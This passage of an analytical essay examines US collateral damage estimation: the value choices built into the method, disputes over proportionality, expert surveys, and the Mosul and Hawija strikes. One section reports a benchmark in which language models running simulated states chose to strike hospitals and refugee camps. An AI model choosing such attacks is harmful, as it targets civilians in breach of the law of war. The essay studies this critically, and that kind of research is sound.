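| Confirming that a building is the intended target | Uncertain forecast | More intelligence |
| Predicting how many people will be in a house | Uncertain forecast | Observation before the strike |
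| Setting the level of risk at the edge of the hazard area | Policy choice | A decision by whoever sets the rule |
| Leaving out passers-by whom nobody can predict | Policy choice | A decision by whoever sets the rule |
| Applying a casualty factor of 1.0 or 0.25 | Uncertain forecast and policy choice | Data on past strikes, but only in part |
| Measuring to the nearest or the weakest building | Policy choice, left to the analyst | Assessing every building separately |
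| Choosing a weapon that spares civilians but endangers the aircrew | Moral weighing | No test; the commander decides |
| Judging how much the target matters | Uncertain forecast and moral weighing | Intelligence, but only in part |
| Deciding whether the harm would be excessive | Moral weighing | No test; the commander decides |

Even the estimates of physical effects are inexact. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the data come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, all of which vary. More testing would narrow that uncertainty, but it would not determine how much risk to accept.

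The last column also helps a reviewer decide whom to question. If the estimate was too low because a house held three families, the reviewer should ask what the intelligence staff knew. If the bomb hit people on a passing bus, the analyst may have followed every rule, and the reviewer should ask why the rules leave out buses.

### Value choices inside the estimate

The Joint Chiefs describe the risk inside a hazard area as "unacceptable" and base each effects radius on an "acceptable" threshold. Weapons tests can show how the risk falls with distance, but not where it becomes acceptable. In the rocket store example, an outdoor market 85 meters from the aimpoint was just outside the 80-meter radius for a delay fuze, so nobody had to estimate casualties there. With a stricter threshold, the same bomb might have a radius of 150 meters. The market would then be inside the hazard area, and the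 commander would receive a casualty estimate.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis, because the evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An analyst who reports a low result also accepts a hypothesis, that the danger to nearby civilians is small enough to end the assessment.

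Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. An analyst who followed this advice might tell the commander that each person in the market had an 8 percent chance of a serious wound. The commander would then have to decide whether that risk was acceptable, which would make the value choice visible. But a commander with dozens of targets a day would face many more such decisions, and two commanders might treat identical markets differently. The Joint Chiefs want every command to apply the method the same way, and a fixed threshold makes that easier.

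#### Whom analysts count

Before analysts can count civilians, someone has to decide who qualifies as a civilian. A Just Security article by authors who have served in military operations notes that lawyers still dispute when people lose civilian protection by taking part in the fighting or belonging to an armed group. They also dispute whether the law requires forces to treat someone of doubtful status as a civilian.

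Suppose the command post in the casualty example belongs to an armed group, and four people cook and clean there by day. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, people who only do such work are generally civilians. The US *Law of War Manual* defines membership in an armed group more broadly. If staff treat the four as civilians, the command post becomes a dual-use target and the daytime estimate rises from 10 to 14. The estimate stays at 10 if staff treat them as members of the group, even though the bomb would have the same effect on them.

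#### What analysts assume when facts are missing

The default assumptions do not all err in the same direction:

| What staff do not know | What they assume | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in a dual-use building | Everyone is a civilian | Too high |
| Whether a human shield is there by choice | The person is protected | Too high |
| What a nearby building is made of | An average effects radius | Too high for strong buildings, too low for weak ones |
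| How many people live in a tent | The density for poor rural housing | Too low if families are crowded together |
| Whether anyone will be passing | Nobody will be | Too low |
| Whether ammunition at the target will explode | It will not | Too low |

The Joint Chiefs call the method's result a "conservative characterization" of the risk. That is fair for the assumptions about whether people are civilians, but less so for those about whether people are present or what else might explode. The difference is practical, because if analysts had to assume a crowd on every empty road, almost every strike in a town would have a high result.

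Commanders can sometimes replace a default assumption with an observation. The Just Security article describes using one drone to guide the weapon and a second to look for people approaching the target. If no drone is available to look, the estimate still includes no passers-by, and the commander has to remember that nobody checked whether there were any.

#### Which building to measure

In the command post example, the choice between the nearest and the weakest building could raise the daytime estimate from 10 to 75. The Joint Chiefs leave this choice to the analyst, who must take account of the rules of engagement and current policy.

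This value choice is unusual because more work can largely remove it. Assessing each building separately takes longer but gives a more refined casualty estimate. If an analyst used only the nearest building, a reviewer should therefore ask whether there was time to assess them all, and whether the analyst chose the approach before or after seeing how each approach would affect the total.

### What the estimate leaves out

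A collateral damage estimate contains no figure for the military advantage of a strike. The Joint Chiefs write that the method helps commanders balance risk to the mission, risk to friendly forces and risk of collateral damage. The risk to the mission is the chance that the strike will fail, which does not measure the military advantage of success.

The casualty estimate also leaves out how likely the strike is to produce the military advantage. Suppose the bomb in the first example has an 80 percent chance of bringing the bridge down, and there is a 50 percent chance that the enemy has no other way to move supplies. The chance that the strike will delay any supplies is then 40 percent. If commanders approved ten strikes like this one, each with an estimate of eight casualties, they should expect 80 casualties and four delays, or 20 casualties for each delay.

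A weaponeer can calculate the first of those percentages, but the second depends on intelligence about the enemy's options, and staff may never write it down. The commander may then be comparing a specific number of casualties with a phrase such as "disrupts enemy logistics", which is vague enough to justify almost any number. It would be harder to justify a strike this way if staff had to record what the enemy would be unable to do, for how long, and with what probability, before they saw the casualty estimate.

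It is also unclear which advantage counts. The ICRC devoted one session of an expert meeting on proportionality to this question and another to whether the safety of the attacker's own forces is relevant. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts.

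Suppose a commander wants to isolate a town by destroying five bridges, with eight casualties expected at each. Destroying one bridge achieves little unless the other four also fall, so it makes sense to consider the operation as a whole. The commander must then weigh the isolation of the town against all 40 expected casualties. If staff instead present the strikes separately and cite the isolation of the town each time, they count the same advantage five times, each time against only eight casualties.

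### Can anyone compare lives with military advantage?

Some critics argue that nobody can apply the proportionality rule as written, because one thing can exceed another only if both are on the same scale, and civilian deaths and delayed supplies have no common unit. On this view, a commander who calls eight casualties excessive is only expressing a preference.

People can compare civilian harm with military advantage even though the two have no common unit. Courts decide how much money to award for a lost leg, and most people would agree that killing 200 civilians to destroy one truck is excessive, although nobody has worked out how many lives a truck is worth.

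A harder version of the argument concerns close cases. Suppose a commander cannot decide whether to destroy a bridge, which would cause an estimated eight casualties, or leave it standing. If the two options were exactly equal, lowering the estimate to seven would make attacking the better choice. But most people who were unsure at eight would still be unsure at seven, so the options do not seem equal, and neither seems better. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of reasoning to argue that some options are incommensurable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can still compare such options, which she calls "on a par".

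This difficulty does not affect clear cases. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

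The wording of the rule matters a great deal in close cases. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so a commander who honestly can't tell whether it is may go ahead. If the law instead allowed an attack only when the advantage clearly outweighed the harm, a commander with the same doubt would have to hold back. The states that drafted the rule chose how it treats doubt, and better estimates can't change that.

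The Just Security article calls proportionality a highly subjective judgment because it compares "dissimilar values" that are hard to measure. It concludes that the duty to take precautions protects civilians more in practice. This is plausible because precautions often don't require such a comparison. A commander can choose the smaller of two equally effective bombs without deciding what the target is worth. The comparison becomes necessary only if the smaller bomb is less likely to work or puts the aircrew in more danger.

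### What experts decided when given the same attacks

Whether people compare harm and advantage consistently enough for the law to work is partly an empirical question. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Unreliable Protection*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* lists the participants as 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in law or the ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. All were asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios.

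The researchers tested whether experts' answers converged, changed with relevant facts, and resisted bias. Academics and officers responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, while the public did less well. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement among themselves.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained the problem to the Israel Democracy Institute in terms of a coefficient:

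permitted casualties = coefficient × military value

Suppose one expert would accept 4 casualties to destroy a headquarters and another would accept 40. If half the staff leave, halving the headquarters' military value, the first expert lowers the limit to 2 and the second to 20. Both have applied the rule sensibly, but the second expert's coefficient is still ten times larger. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that nobody could say what the coefficient should be and the researchers had hoped experts would help them find it.

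The rule is still of some use despite this disagreement. Both experts would approve an attack on the full headquarters with 2 expected casualties and reject one with 100, but they would disagree about anything from 5 to 40. How much protection the rule gives therefore depends on how many real strikes fall within that range, which a survey of two invented scenarios cannot show.

The experiment has other limits. The participants had no staff or legal adviser to consult, and no lives depended on their answers. Naming a maximum number of casualties is also different from approving or refusing a particular strike. Officers from only two countries took part, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the Americans. Lattimer's 2023 assessment of the war in Gaza suggested that the two militaries differed in the opposite way in practice, so survey answers may be a poor guide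 to what an army does in a later war.

An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, had a similarly mixed result. In it, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgments responded to relevant facts, but the researchers also found strong correlational evidence that ideological preferences played a part. The study concerned legal proportionality in general, a test courts also apply to many peacetime policies, so it is only indirect evidence about how commanders judge a strike.

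There are two main proposals for handling the disagreement. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that the law should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterward. Reviewers could check both, but an army could follow a careful process and still accept far too many deaths. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 experiment, proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character and motives of the person who decides. A callous commander would fail this test even with a low collateral damage estimate, but this approach gives little help when two conscientious commanders disagree.

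The 2020 results give anyone reviewing a strike a reason not to rely on one expert's opinion on whether the harm was excessive. Unless the case is extreme, another equally qualified expert might disagree. It is usually more reliable to ask whether the commander knew the relevant facts and gave reasons that took them into account.

### An aid to judgment or a substitute for it?

The Joint Chiefs require senior commanders to apply the estimation method when they evaluate proportionality, but also expect them to use "sound judgment." The Just Security article describes the method as the most important of several procedures for avoiding civilian harm. It also reports that Human Rights Watch, a frequent critic of US strikes, has called the method the military's best means of minimizing civilian casualties.

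The political scientist John Emery argues in *Probabilities towards Death* (2020) that estimation software has helped turn an ethical question into a technical one, so that calculating probable deaths replaces due care. The philosopher Michael Walzer uses "due care" to mean a positive effort to spare civilians, even if soldiers must accept some extra risk. In Emery's view, a commander may feel that a strike is ethical because the software has estimated an acceptable number of deaths.

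The 2015 instruction gives some support to both views. A Level 5 worksheet lists every affected house, school and shop separately, which makes the people inside harder to overlook. But if the result is low at Level 2, nobody has to find out who lives just outside the hazard area, and the commander receives no casualty figure. The Joint Chiefs also treat added danger to the aircrew mainly as a drawback of protecting civilians. Walzer would say soldiers sometimes have a duty to accept that danger, and an analyst cannot determine from a table how much they should accept.

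Emery's criticism is strongest when a low estimate ends the discussion. It is weaker as an argument against estimating at all, because a commander who knows nothing about the houses near a target cannot take care to spare the people in them. A worksheet could make a commander think harder about one strike, but after hundreds of strikes it could become just a form to fill in. People may also accept a computer's figure too readily.

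The Just Security article warns that the procedures it describes come mostly from counterinsurgency campaigns, and that many would not work against an enemy of similar strength. If a headquarters has to approve hundreds of strikes a day, it may keep the quick parts of the method, such as looking up a radius, and lose the slow discussion that made the method an aid to judgment.

### Attempts to compute the weighing

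Several researchers have tried to represent part of the proportionality judgment in software, but in each case people still have to supply the values that determine the result.

#### The ethical governor and preset limits

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the robotics researcher Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack an armed robot is about to make and blocks it if it breaks a rule. For proportionality, the program searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to work and keeps civilian harm within the amount allowed for the target's military necessity.

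That search resembles the search for a better weapon and aimpoint in Levels 2 to 4, and a computer can do it faster than a person. But people have to specify how necessary each target is and how much harm each degree of necessity permits. The second input is Sulitzeanu-Kenan's coefficient. The computer can apply the chosen coefficient consistently, but it can't show that the choice was right.

The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested a simpler approach in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). A military could program an autonomous weapon with the maximum civilian harm it may cause when attacking a certain kind of target, such as a tank, and commanders could adjust this limit for the circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage robustly on their own in the near future.

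A preset limit would play a larger role in the decision to attack than the old casualty cut-offs did, because an autonomous weapon that stayed within it could attack without anyone's approval. The limit would therefore have to be right for every tank the weapon might encounter. One tank may be leading an assault on a town while another has been in a repair yard for a month, and a limit that suits the first would be far too high for the second. A cautious military could set the limit for the least valuable tank, but this would often prevent lawful attacks.

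A limit on civilian casualties is easiest to defend when it is so low that the military advantage hardly matters. In 2013, the Obama administration adopted a policy requiring near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The first Trump administration kept this standard, according to the Just Security article. Staff could apply it without weighing civilian lives against military advantage, although they still had to judge how certain they were.

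#### A simulated proportionality score

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a human planner and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In its invented scenario, a cyberattack would shut down the command servers of an enemy air defense network for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The network is in a coastal city, and the attack might also cut hospital data links and maritime traffic controls.

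The model follows six quantities over a one-hour planning period, including the planner's expertise, the planner's trust in the AI and the amount of authority the AI has. The researchers set the starting values and the weights. For example, authority changes according to this formula:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The initial change in the AI's authority is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority at first. If the researchers had given uncertainty a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.25, the AI would have begun to lose authority immediately, even though the air defenses and the hospital would be the same.

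The proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the planning period, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the team would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack. But the score fell partly because the military advantage in the model depends on how much authority the AI has. When trust in the AI collapsed, it lost authority and the calculated advantage became negative. Shutting down an air defense network is worth the same to the pilots whether or not a planner trusts the software.

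The simulation may be useful for studying how a planning team behaves under uncertainty. It is weak evidence that anyone can calculate proportionality, because the researchers chose the numbers that put civilian harm and military advantage on one scale. The law also has no rule about how long a score must stay positive.

#### Rules that trigger protective measures

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) has a more limited aim. It models what might happen to civilians when forces attack an enemy's AI system, such as one that shares computers with a hospital. The model describes the type, duration, spread, severity and probability of the harm, then applies fixed rules to the result.

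One rule calls for protective measures if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". A reviewer can see which values triggered the rule, which is an advantage over an unexplained judgment. But the researchers chose the cut-offs. An attack with a 74 percent chance of severe harm would not trigger this rule, and neither would one certain to cause harm one grade lower. The duty to take feasible precautions has no such minimum, so a commander who relied on this rule alone could miss measures that the law requires.

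The model links each assessment to a human decision-maker who is responsible for it. Maathuis and Cools demonstrated it on one invented cyberattack, so its rules are still untested on the conflicting and incomplete information of a real operation.

#### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let language models choose the targets themselves. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn crisis. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

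Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a fixed casualty value, the average of three historical attacks. The value was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital.

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA 3.1 did so in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 percent. On average, LLaMA 3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These strikes were a small share of the 252 choices that six countries could make by taking three actions on each of 14 turns, but even one deliberate attack on a hospital is a serious violation. The average casualty value of the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

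The models' choices reveal little about proportionality. Attacking a refugee camp breaks the rule against targeting civilians, however great the military advantage. Proportionality matters when a lawful target has civilians in or near it, but Drinkall gave the military targets no casualty values. The dual-use strikes are closer to a proportionality problem, since the army might depend on a bridge or port, but there is no measure of what destroying it would achieve, so a casualty value of 30 is not enough to judge whether a strike was excessive.

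The average can also mislead. A model that attacked 20 bridges, with 100 expected casualties in total, would average 5 per target. A model that attacked one railway station, with 30 expected casualties, would average 30 and so look six times as tolerant of civilian harm.

Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half its actions were strikes or similar uses of force, and that the casualty values ignore conditions such as population density and time of day. All three models were general-purpose versions with no military training, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The results are therefore better evidence that models can differ under the same instructions than of how any system now in use would behave. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

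The benchmark has no human results for comparison. Officers could play the same scenarios, and it would be alarming if they attacked hospitals as often as LLaMA 3.1 did. The comparison would be less clear for the dual-use targets. De Wijze and colleagues found that officers disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable, so their answers would probably span a range of casualty values. Someone would still have to decide which part of that range a model should match.

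## How well estimates match actual civilian harm

An estimate that a strike will kill or injure eight people can be checked against the facts, even though whether eight casualties would be excessive is partly a question of values. Staff could test their estimates by recording each one before the strike and comparing it with the casualties counted afterward. Hardly any such comparisons are public. The best-known statistics about the method measure how often strikes harm civilians at all, rather than how accurate the estimates are.

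### McNeal's figures

In late 2011, McNeal reported in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the estimation method caused collateral damage. He attributed 70 percent of those cases to failed positive identification, 22 percent to weapons that malfunctioned and 8 percent to a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm. At those rates, fewer than 100 of 10,000 operations would cause collateral damage, and a commander would have knowingly accepted the harm in fewer than eight.

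McNeal wrote in his guest post that the figures cover US Central Command. He based the paper on interviews, training materials, press accounts and official documents, some of which became public through lawsuits or WikiLeaks. Neither the post nor his published summary gives the years, the number of operations or the specific source of the percentages. He called the paper a draft and prefaced his conclusion with "Assuming my statistics and description are accurate".

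The number of strikes reviewed matters because harmful strikes are rare. Even if 2 percent of strikes harmed civilians, a command that reviewed only 100 would have about a 13 percent chance of finding no harmful ones. If it reviewed several thousand, an observed rate below 1 percent would be much stronger evidence that the true rate is low.

It is also unclear what McNeal counted. His summary refers to "collateral damage", which would include damage to civilian property, while his post gives the same percentages for civilian casualties. He writes that the method is designed to keep the probability of collateral damage in any pre-planned operation below 10 percent. But the 10 percent threshold in the 2015 instruction is the risk to one person at the edge of the hazard area. A rate below 1 percent for whole operations therefore does not show that the method performs ten times better than intended.

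McNeal's rate excludes some of the most dangerous strikes, those carried out when troops needed emergency support or a pilot was acting in self-defense. He writes that all other air-to-ground operations in Afghanistan were pre-planned from June 2009. One special operations task force noticed that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting troops struck compounds. After its commander restricted those strikes, the number of incidents fell dramatically. McNeal acknowledges that forces cannot always follow the estimation process in combat.

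A rate per operation also doesn't measure how many civilians each strike harmed. If five strikes in 1,000 harm civilians, the rate is 0.5 percent whether each of those five injures one person or kills 100.

#### The missing cause

McNeal's three causes add up to 100 percent, which leaves no share for strikes that hit the right target with a working weapon but kill people nobody expected to be there. Such strikes would best test an estimate. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, examined the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They discuss five kinds of targeting error: misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, civilians who enter the area after the weapon's release, and mistakes in assessing proportionality. McNeal has no separate category for the second, third or fourth. His sources may have counted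 undetected civilians as failures of identification, but he does not define the term that broadly.

The estimate does not account for misidentified targets or malfunctioning weapons, the two largest causes on McNeal's list. If his percentages are right, 92 percent of the strikes that harmed civilians had causes outside the calculation. That is a good reason to put more effort into identifying targets, but it does not show that the casualty estimates were accurate.

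Investigators on the ground have found much higher rates of harm. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The US-led coalition's own figures for Iraq implied one in 157. The gap shows how much a rate below 1 percent can depend on who does the counting. It does not refute McNeal's result, because Khan and Gopal studied a later campaign and their three areas may not represent the whole country.

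### What calibration would involve

Calibrating the method means comparing many estimates with the actual casualties, then correcting any consistent error. Suppose a command's estimates for a group of strikes total 40 casualties, and 60 occur. The ratio of actual to estimated casualties is 1.5. If similar strikes keep producing that ratio, the command should expect about 15 casualties when its estimate is 10.

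An overall ratio can conceal errors in opposite directions, as these invented figures show:

| Places at risk | Estimated casualties | Actual casualties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor places | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Buildings | 15 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would make the forecasts for outdoor places worse, raising them from 25 to 37.5 when 10 casualties occurred. The forecasts for buildings would rise to 22.5, still less than half the actual number. The command would do better to correct each group separately, provided it had enough strikes in each to distinguish a consistent error from chance.

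Improving the estimates also requires knowing why they were wrong. Suppose an analyst expected 40 people in the affected part of a building, applied a casualty factor of 0.25 and forecast ten casualties, but 20 occurred. There may have been 80 people inside, a quarter of whom were hurt, or 40 people, half of whom were hurt. If the analyst undercounted the people, the remedy is better population data; if the count was right, it is a higher casualty factor. Investigators can't tell which error occurred unless they also learn how many people inside were unharmed.

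The comparison should also include strikes that never reached Level 5. Staff may have no casualty figure for a strike rated low at Level 3, but they still judged the risk acceptable. If a command left such strikes out, it would miss many of the cases in which it expected no civilian harm but civilians were harmed.

The hardest part is counting actual casualties. Suppose staff review the group with 40 estimated casualties only from the air and find 20 of the 60 actual casualties. They would calculate a ratio of actual to estimated casualties of 0.5 instead of 1.5 and conclude that the method overestimates casualties. They might then cut an estimate of 10 to 5 when they should have raised it to 15. Calibrating against a bad count can therefore produce worse estimates than not calibrating.

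### The dispute over whether it can be done

Lewis and Goodman wrote in *Civilian Casualties* (March 2018) that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Larry Lewis had co-written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, and Ryan Goodman is a law professor. Their piece is a short online article, though later accounts call it a study, and it contains no calibration. Lewis and Goodman propose one and point out that the results could show overestimates as well as underestimates. If the method exaggerated the danger of some kinds of strike, commanders could use force more freely in those strikes without adding to the harm.

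Their statement leaves open whether parts of the method have been tested. The Joint Staff said in its 2009 briefing that specialists update the technical data on weapons every six months. Weapons tests can show how far fragments fly, but not whether six people or 30 were in the house.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2021 that it regularly updated the collateral damage estimation method using analysis of weapons and strikes. It saw no need for statistics on how effective the estimation software was in operations. Spokesman Mike Howard called such statistics impractical because civilian casualties also depend on the enemy's conduct, the circumstances of each operation and other protective measures.

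Lewis strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical and necessary because he and his colleagues had seen differences between predicted and actual collateral damage.

Howard's objection applies to studies of whether a tool reduces casualties, because researchers would have to know how many people would have died without it. Checking calibration requires only the forecast and the outcome. Meteorologists, for example, can check whether it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance. Evidence of casualties is harder to collect than rainfall measurements, but that does not make the comparison impossible.

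Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting analyst, also said he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones in more than 20 years of work on the subject. He said the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had investigated on the ground until 2015. His and Lewis's accounts appear to conflict with the Pentagon's assurance about strike analysis, unless that analysis mainly concerned whether weapons worked as expected.

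Lewis told Defense Daily that calibration was lacking because no part of the military was responsible for this kind of work and no resources were set aside for it. The 2010 study had already recommended checking estimates against real data. The defense secretary approved a further review of civilian casualties in 2018, but Lewis said very little had followed.

#### RAND's assessment and what came after

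Congress ordered an independent assessment of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties. The research organization RAND carried it out with CNA, a nonprofit research group where Lewis worked. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, military personnel and staff of nongovernmental organizations for *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. They found a strong commitment to the law of war but considerable weaknesses in how the Pentagon assessed, investigated and responded to civilian harm.

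Investigators usually did not connect an incident with earlier ones. According to the interviews, even people involved in a strike often did not see the results of the investigation. A crew whose forecast was badly wrong might therefore keep making the same assumption. McNerney and colleagues recommended a standard report for every incident and a better system for storing the data, both of which would be needed to calibrate forecasts.

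Lewis co-authored this assessment, the 2010 study and the 2018 article, so the three are not independent findings. However, the RAND team had access to official records and many witnesses.

CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) still described US efforts to reduce civilian harm as inconsistent. It is not publicly known whether any review ordered that year compared estimates with outcomes, or whether staff completed one before the second Trump administration dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian protection program. The current edition of the collateral damage estimation instruction is restricted, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone has corrected its population densities or casualty factors in response to past strikes.

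### Why military counts miss casualties

Lewis and Goodman point out that drone video may show several bodies outside a collapsed building but not the dozens under the rubble. The undercount is likely to be largest when a strike brings down an occupied house, which is also when an accurate count matters most.

Outside reports can fill some of the gap. According to McNerney and colleagues, a 2018 Joint Staff review found that external sources accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The Pentagon's total may still be too low, since record-keepers may never have learned of some deaths. But independent estimates can be too high, as Lewis and Goodman acknowledge, so a reviewer cannot simply choose the larger number.

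The standard of proof also affects the total. In its report on casualties in 2024, the U.S. Department of Defense counted only incidents in which it judged civilian casualties more likely than not. That test is reasonable for a single report but can distort a sum. Suppose ten reports each describe five civilian casualties, and each report has a 40 percent chance of being true. The official total would be zero, although the best estimate is 20. At 60 percent, the official total would be 50 and the best estimate 30. McNerney and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon use a range of estimates, and found that in practice it demanded more evidence than its stated standard required.

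Hathaway and Khan list other weaknesses in the military's assessments, including inadequate video, incomplete strike logs and units that investigated themselves. They describe a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, where the ground commander had received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. The unit that ordered the strike also assessed the casualties. Central Command later reported 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead, but it did not classify another 60 as civilians, partly because women and children sometimes fought for the Islamic State. The number of civilian deaths to compare with an estimate could therefore be anywhere from four to 64.

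Visiting the sites would help, but in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis said the military had objected that it lacked the resources and that visits would put its forces at greater risk. He suggested that the military combine its video and intelligence with information from other groups. Garlasco noted that the United Nations had investigated air strikes in hostile areas, and thought the Pentagon could too.

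Investigators would not need to visit every site. Suppose they chose 50 strikes at random from 1,000, including some with no reported casualties. If air reviews had found ten casualties at those 50 sites and visits found 30, staff could estimate that air reviews detect about a third of casualties. They could then correct the total for the group in which air review found 20 casualties to 60, which would restore the ratio of 1.5. Random selection matters because sites that attract journalists are likely to be the worst ones.

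### Mosul, March 2017

On March 17, 2017, two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul threatened Iraqi troops within 65 meters. US forces dropped a guided bomb in the 500-pound class with a delay fuze. The bomb killed the snipers and, according to the Pentagon's investigation, set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building. US investigators later found that the strike killed 105 civilians.

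Nobody made even an informal estimate for the building just before the strike. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved it, told investigators that the threat was immediate and that pattern-of-life information indicated a low probability of civilians inside. But bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days, according to Defense Daily, and Central Command received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high.

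This was a failure to apply the method, although the danger to the Iraqi troops partly explains it. But applying the method might not have produced a good forecast. Suppose the building had 3,000 square feet of floor space and the analyst used the daytime density of 2 people per 1,000 square feet from the earlier example. Even with a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate would have been 6 casualties. To reach 105, the analyst would have needed a density of 35 people per 1,000 square feet. An analyst who trusted the pattern-of-life information might have forecast no casualties.

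Making an estimate could still have helped, because someone would have had to ask when anybody had last seen the inside of the building or the people going in. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known how many civilians were there. On that account, the deaths resulted from the commander having the wrong facts, not from his view of what was proportionate.

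The choice of bomb is also open to criticism. The strike director said that low-collateral versions were available but that staff usually reserved them for Category I places such as schools, mosques and hospitals. This practice can give an empty mosque more protection than a crowded house. Emery, the political scientist who criticizes estimation software, told Defense Daily that the attack was negligent and that due care required the smallest possible bomb, even if it might not destroy the target. A smaller bomb might have spared people in the building, but it could also have set off the planted explosives.

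Isler recommended changes in tactics to reduce the risk to civilians trapped in buildings. These changes may prevent some deaths, but they do not show how inaccurate estimates for occupied buildings usually are. Lewis believed that the error was systematic and that strikes on structures repeatedly caused casualties nobody had anticipated when approving them.

### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of June 2–3, 2015, Dutch F-16s in the US-led coalition bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding district. The Dutch government, which publicly accepted responsibility only in 2019, estimated that about 70 people died, including civilians and fighters. In 2022, field researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi organization Al-Ghad documented at least 85 civilian deaths.

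The Dutch defense ministry told parliament that staff had expected no civilian casualties. The ratio of actual to estimated casualties is therefore undefined, because it would require dividing the 85 actual casualties by zero. Anyone calibrating the method has to group strikes with a forecast of zero separately and calculate their average casualties. If 99 similar strikes had harmed nobody, the average would be 0.85 per strike. That is well above zero, but it would be of little use to a commander considering the next bomb factory, who would also need to know that the danger came from a few very large explosions.

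Staff had made an estimate for this strike, unlike at Mosul. Its main problem was that the method leaves out secondary explosions. Version B of the instruction, which states this exclusion, came out six months after the strike, but bombing a place full of explosives was dangerous regardless of what the instruction said.

A rough calculation shows how large the omission can be. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. If a factory holds 1,000 times as much explosive as the bomb, that distance is about ten times as great, so 40 meters becomes 400. The result is uncertain because the amount in the factory may be unknown, and some of it may not explode or may explode at different times. Planners could still check whether any of several plausible amounts would endanger the nearest homes.

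A Dutch commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. It criticized the Dutch military for relying too heavily on information from its coalition partners and paying too little attention to the civilians near the target. The method's worksheet left out the danger of a larger explosion, but the officers could still have weighed it if they had known more about who lived nearby.

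### Telling the failures apart

A reviewer who knows only that an estimate was wrong cannot tell what to correct, because a bad rule, a wrong fact or a skipped step can each lead to the same number of unexpected deaths.

| What went wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff misidentified the target | Kabul, 2021 | Better checks on identity |
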